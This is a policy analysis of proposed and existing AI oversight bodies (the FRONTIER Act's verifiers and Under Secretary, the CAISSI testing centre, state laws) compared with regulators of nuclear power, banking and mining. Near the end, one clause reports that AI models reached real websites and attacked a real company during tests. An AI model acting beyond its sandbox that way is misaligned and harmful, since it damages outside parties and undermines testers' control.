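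The Justice Department can prosecute, and in November it announced its own AI task force. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This could prevent duplicated work, but political appointees may also hear about a sensitive case early enough to stop it. The task force must also advise on laws that promote AI innovation "without burdensome regulation", which gives it a mild dual mandate.

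### The bills in Congress

No law establishes the American testing centre, CAISSI, so a hostile administration could easily abolish it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST and giving it more authority. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in the summer of 2026.

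H.R. 9363 is part of a larger plan. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan put their main safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company's duties would depend on its size:

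- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- If the company had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- At $10 billion, it would also need continuing assessment by an independent verifier with a government licence.

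The two larger categories also have minimum revenues, of $50 million and $5 billion.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. A company that broke an order could pay $10 million a day for each violation.

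The safety standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is weaker than it first appears, because a company has done enough about catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. On a simple reading, a hypothetical model with $100 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage would pass, because its expected loss is $50 billion. A verifier would have to weigh economic benefits as well as danger, and the developer would probably supply many of the estimates of both.

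### Who checks the verifiers

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. The bill would also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence from the industry. If a model turned out to be unsafe, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company didn't carry out.

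These rules would give verifiers a reason to report problems. But each company would hire its own verifier, much as Vale paid the company that certified its dam before the collapse at Brumadinho. A verifier might worry more about losing a big client than about a disaster that will probably never happen. Because disasters are rare, the government would need to check verifiers' routine work rather than wait for accidents to expose the bad ones. Under the bill, GAO would do some of this checking by reporting every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

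Fathom also wants the government to have more power to act early. Under the July bill, a Commerce Secretary who thought a company's safety measures were getting worse couldn't use an emergency order until the risk was imminent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no money for the office and no special power to hire experts, while the June draft offered the testing centre $100 million a year and higher pay. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need.

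The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The American offshore safety regulator inherited staff and manuals, yet took more than six years to write most of its missing procedures. The bill's sponsors could still fix the funding, but a new office would struggle to meet the 180-day deadline even with enough money.

### What the November elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats take control in January 2027, when any bill the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

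A minority in the Senate can block most bills that have fewer than 60 supporters, so Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour and no more seats changed hands. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests putting money for the testing centre into a bill that the president can't easily refuse, such as the yearly defence bill. Wiblin wants much stricter regulation of AI but thinks strong rules would be hard to pass without another shocking incident.

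By December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of companies that use AI to build better AI. It would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the July version would stop states from adding new duties for developers in the areas it covers. These changes may win over Democrats who disliked the original, but they could lose the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

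Congress can change how the testing centre works without passing a law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a guide for companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the centre's mission has changed since its two renamings and whether it is still independent. If the centre starts publishing assessments of American models in 2027, lawmakers' questions will be a more likely cause than its new name.

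### State offices and a British proposal

Some American states already have binding rules. In California, large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives the work to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, an established regulator of banks and insurers. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. Trahan's office said the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override all three states' laws.

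New York's arrangement most resembles the one that worked for American savings banks, which moved to a supervisor with its own staff and manuals. But the new office's parent agency knows how to examine banks, not AI models, so the office's main advantage may be the agency's experience in demanding documents from rich companies.

In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Existing regulators each deal with AI in their own fields. A single regulator could spare them from each hiring their own scarce experts, but it could lose knowledge of particular industries, such as how doctors use AI. The committee can only recommend a regulator, so it's too early to judge the design.

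### How the designs compare

The table compares the bodies by six features that seemed to matter in earlier cases. Its last two rows give the best case for each feature and how strong that case is.

| Body | Power to compel | Secure funding | Source of staff | Protection from dismissal | Duty to publish | Separate from promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including fines and restrictions | EU budget | Commission officials and outside specialists | Civil service rules, but no independent board | Partial; much company information is confidential | No |
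| Super Intelligence Force | No | None announced | Senior officials with other jobs | None | None announced | No |
| CAISSI | No | No; $10 million a year, or $20 million under H.R. 9363 | NIST staff and recruits from industry | None for its director | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary (July version) | Yes, through rules and licences; the Secretary can suspend models | None in the bill | Not specified | None | Public register; companies publish redacted audits | No |
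| California and New York | Yes, mainly for reports and safety plans | State budgets | Existing state departments | Elected attorneys general can sue | Yearly reports | Mostly |
| Best earlier case | American coal after the 1969 law | Inspections of American coal mines | Savings banks moved to the OCC | US employment commission in 1981 | Audits of the offshore regulator | Japan's two nuclear regulators |
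| Strength of that case | Fairly strong | Moderate | Strong for banks, weaker elsewhere | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |

The case for the power to compel is fairly strong because the 1969 law gave new powers to a coal regulator that otherwise stayed the same, and the death rate then fell quickly. Japan's second nuclear regulator also had a power over old plants that its predecessor lacked. The case for funding rests on Boden's study of mine inspections, which other economists' results don't clearly support. The offshore regulator left money for environmental work unspent, so funding helps only if managers use it.

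The evidence is weakest for protecting officials from dismissal. The employment commission changed course under a new general counsel, which shows that one appointee can matter a lot, but not that protection makes officials stricter. Protection could equally keep a lenient official in place. The offshore audits are more direct evidence for publishing findings, because the regulator wrote many of its missing procedures after GAO published its criticism. But GAO is an outside auditor, so requiring the regulator to publish its own findings might work less well.

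None of the bodies has all six features. The FRONTIER Act's office would have strong powers but no funding, a combination Hood's theory of blame avoidance predicts. A less cynical explanation is that the sponsors left funding for later, after committee rules had limited H.R. 9363 to $20 million.

### Moving the centre out of the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Because this could conflict with safety, some lawmakers have discussed moving the testing centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The study in H.R. 9363 would look at the smaller change of making the centre a separate agency within Commerce or placing it in another of the department's offices.

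Biber's theory supports moving the American centre out of the commerce department, because a commerce secretary can point to new investment and exports but not to the cyberattacks that a cautious tester prevented. Japan is the best precedent, since its nuclear regulator became much stricter after the government took it out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But Japan also gave its regulator new powers and restricted where its staff could work next. If the American centre moved without new powers, companies could still refuse to let it test their models.

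The main pressure on the centre also seems to come from above the Commerce Department. White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, and every department answers to the president. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who had reportedly stopped the publications. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. But Commerce had already given up some control by inviting the science adviser and Cairncross to help manage the centre, which they had been doing for about six months.

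The other departments also have conflicts of interest or lack relevant expertise. The Department of Energy has national security expertise but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War wants AI for military use and might not want the public to read about a model's weaknesses. The State Department knows more about treaties than about testing software.

A move would also take up time. The centre is small and has recently lost its director and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano. The offshore regulator repeatedly put off other work while it restructured, and the centre might have to do the same. It might also lose more experts who didn't want to change employer.

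Moving the centre out of NIST would probably achieve little by itself. A law that gave the centre access to models and required it to publish its assessments would deal more directly with what has gone wrong, even if the centre stayed in NIST. Commerce and the White House would have less control over an independent commission, but its independence would not be guaranteed, since Trump dismissed a member of the independent nuclear commission in 2025.

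### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Studies of reorganised regulators usually compare an agency's habits before and after the change. Most AI bodies have no earlier habits, so the evidence about inherited staff has little bearing on a new office, though it will matter if that office absorbs CAISSI. Evidence from new agencies is more relevant. The OTS began as a strict supervisor of savings banks and became lenient over nearly two decades, so a strict first year at the EU's AI Office wouldn't guarantee that it stays strict.

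Frontier AI also has few developers. When hundreds of banks changed supervisor in 2011, economists could compare them with similar banks, but half a dozen AI companies are too few for such a comparison. The American aviation regulator's dependence on Boeing is a closer parallel. One advantage of a small industry is that a regulator could afford to keep inspectors at every company, as the American nuclear regulator does at every plant.

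Independent experts on frontier AI are scarce. AI companies know more about their models than any government does, and they can pay experts more. A legal power to demand documents is less useful if nobody at the regulator can tell what is missing from them. In Japan, for example, an outsider had to tell the nuclear regulator that a company might have manipulated its earthquake data.

People who argue for AI regulation often compare AI with other industries, but the differences limit how useful these comparisons are. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts AI with cars, which government engineers crash-test before publishing the results and setting national standards. The contrast is fair as far as publishing results goes, but a crash test can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, whereas AI models have reached real websites and attacked a real company during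 tests. Developers can also change a model after the government has tested it.

Drug regulation has the same limitation. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed oversight of the most capable AI models based on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Developers would have to prove that a model is safe, instead of the government having to prove that it's dangerous. Critics can reply that a drug treats a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to test. Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm during development. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection, because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

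Also in 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligent AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They proposed tracking computing power, which is easier to monitor than software. But uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, while anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a quarter of the calculations, a model that now needs 2 × 10²⁶ would need only 5 × 10²⁵ and would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The July version of the Act lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it.

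Clayton has pointed to financial regulators as a model for AI. The evidence on bank supervision is the best available, but bank examiners can see whether borrowers repay their loans, and they have a long history of bank failures to learn from. AI testers have no comparable record of which test results come before a catastrophe. The bank study therefore supports giving AI companies a capable and demanding supervisor, but it doesn't show what that supervisor should look for.

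Rules for AI also go out of date quickly, as Fathom argues. A detailed checklist for AI would probably become outdated faster than the ones used by American mine inspectors or Japan's nuclear regulator. A safety case like the ones for British oil platforms should last longer, because the company must update it as its technology changes. But an AI regulator would probably find it even harder to challenge companies' safety cases than Britain's offshore regulator did.
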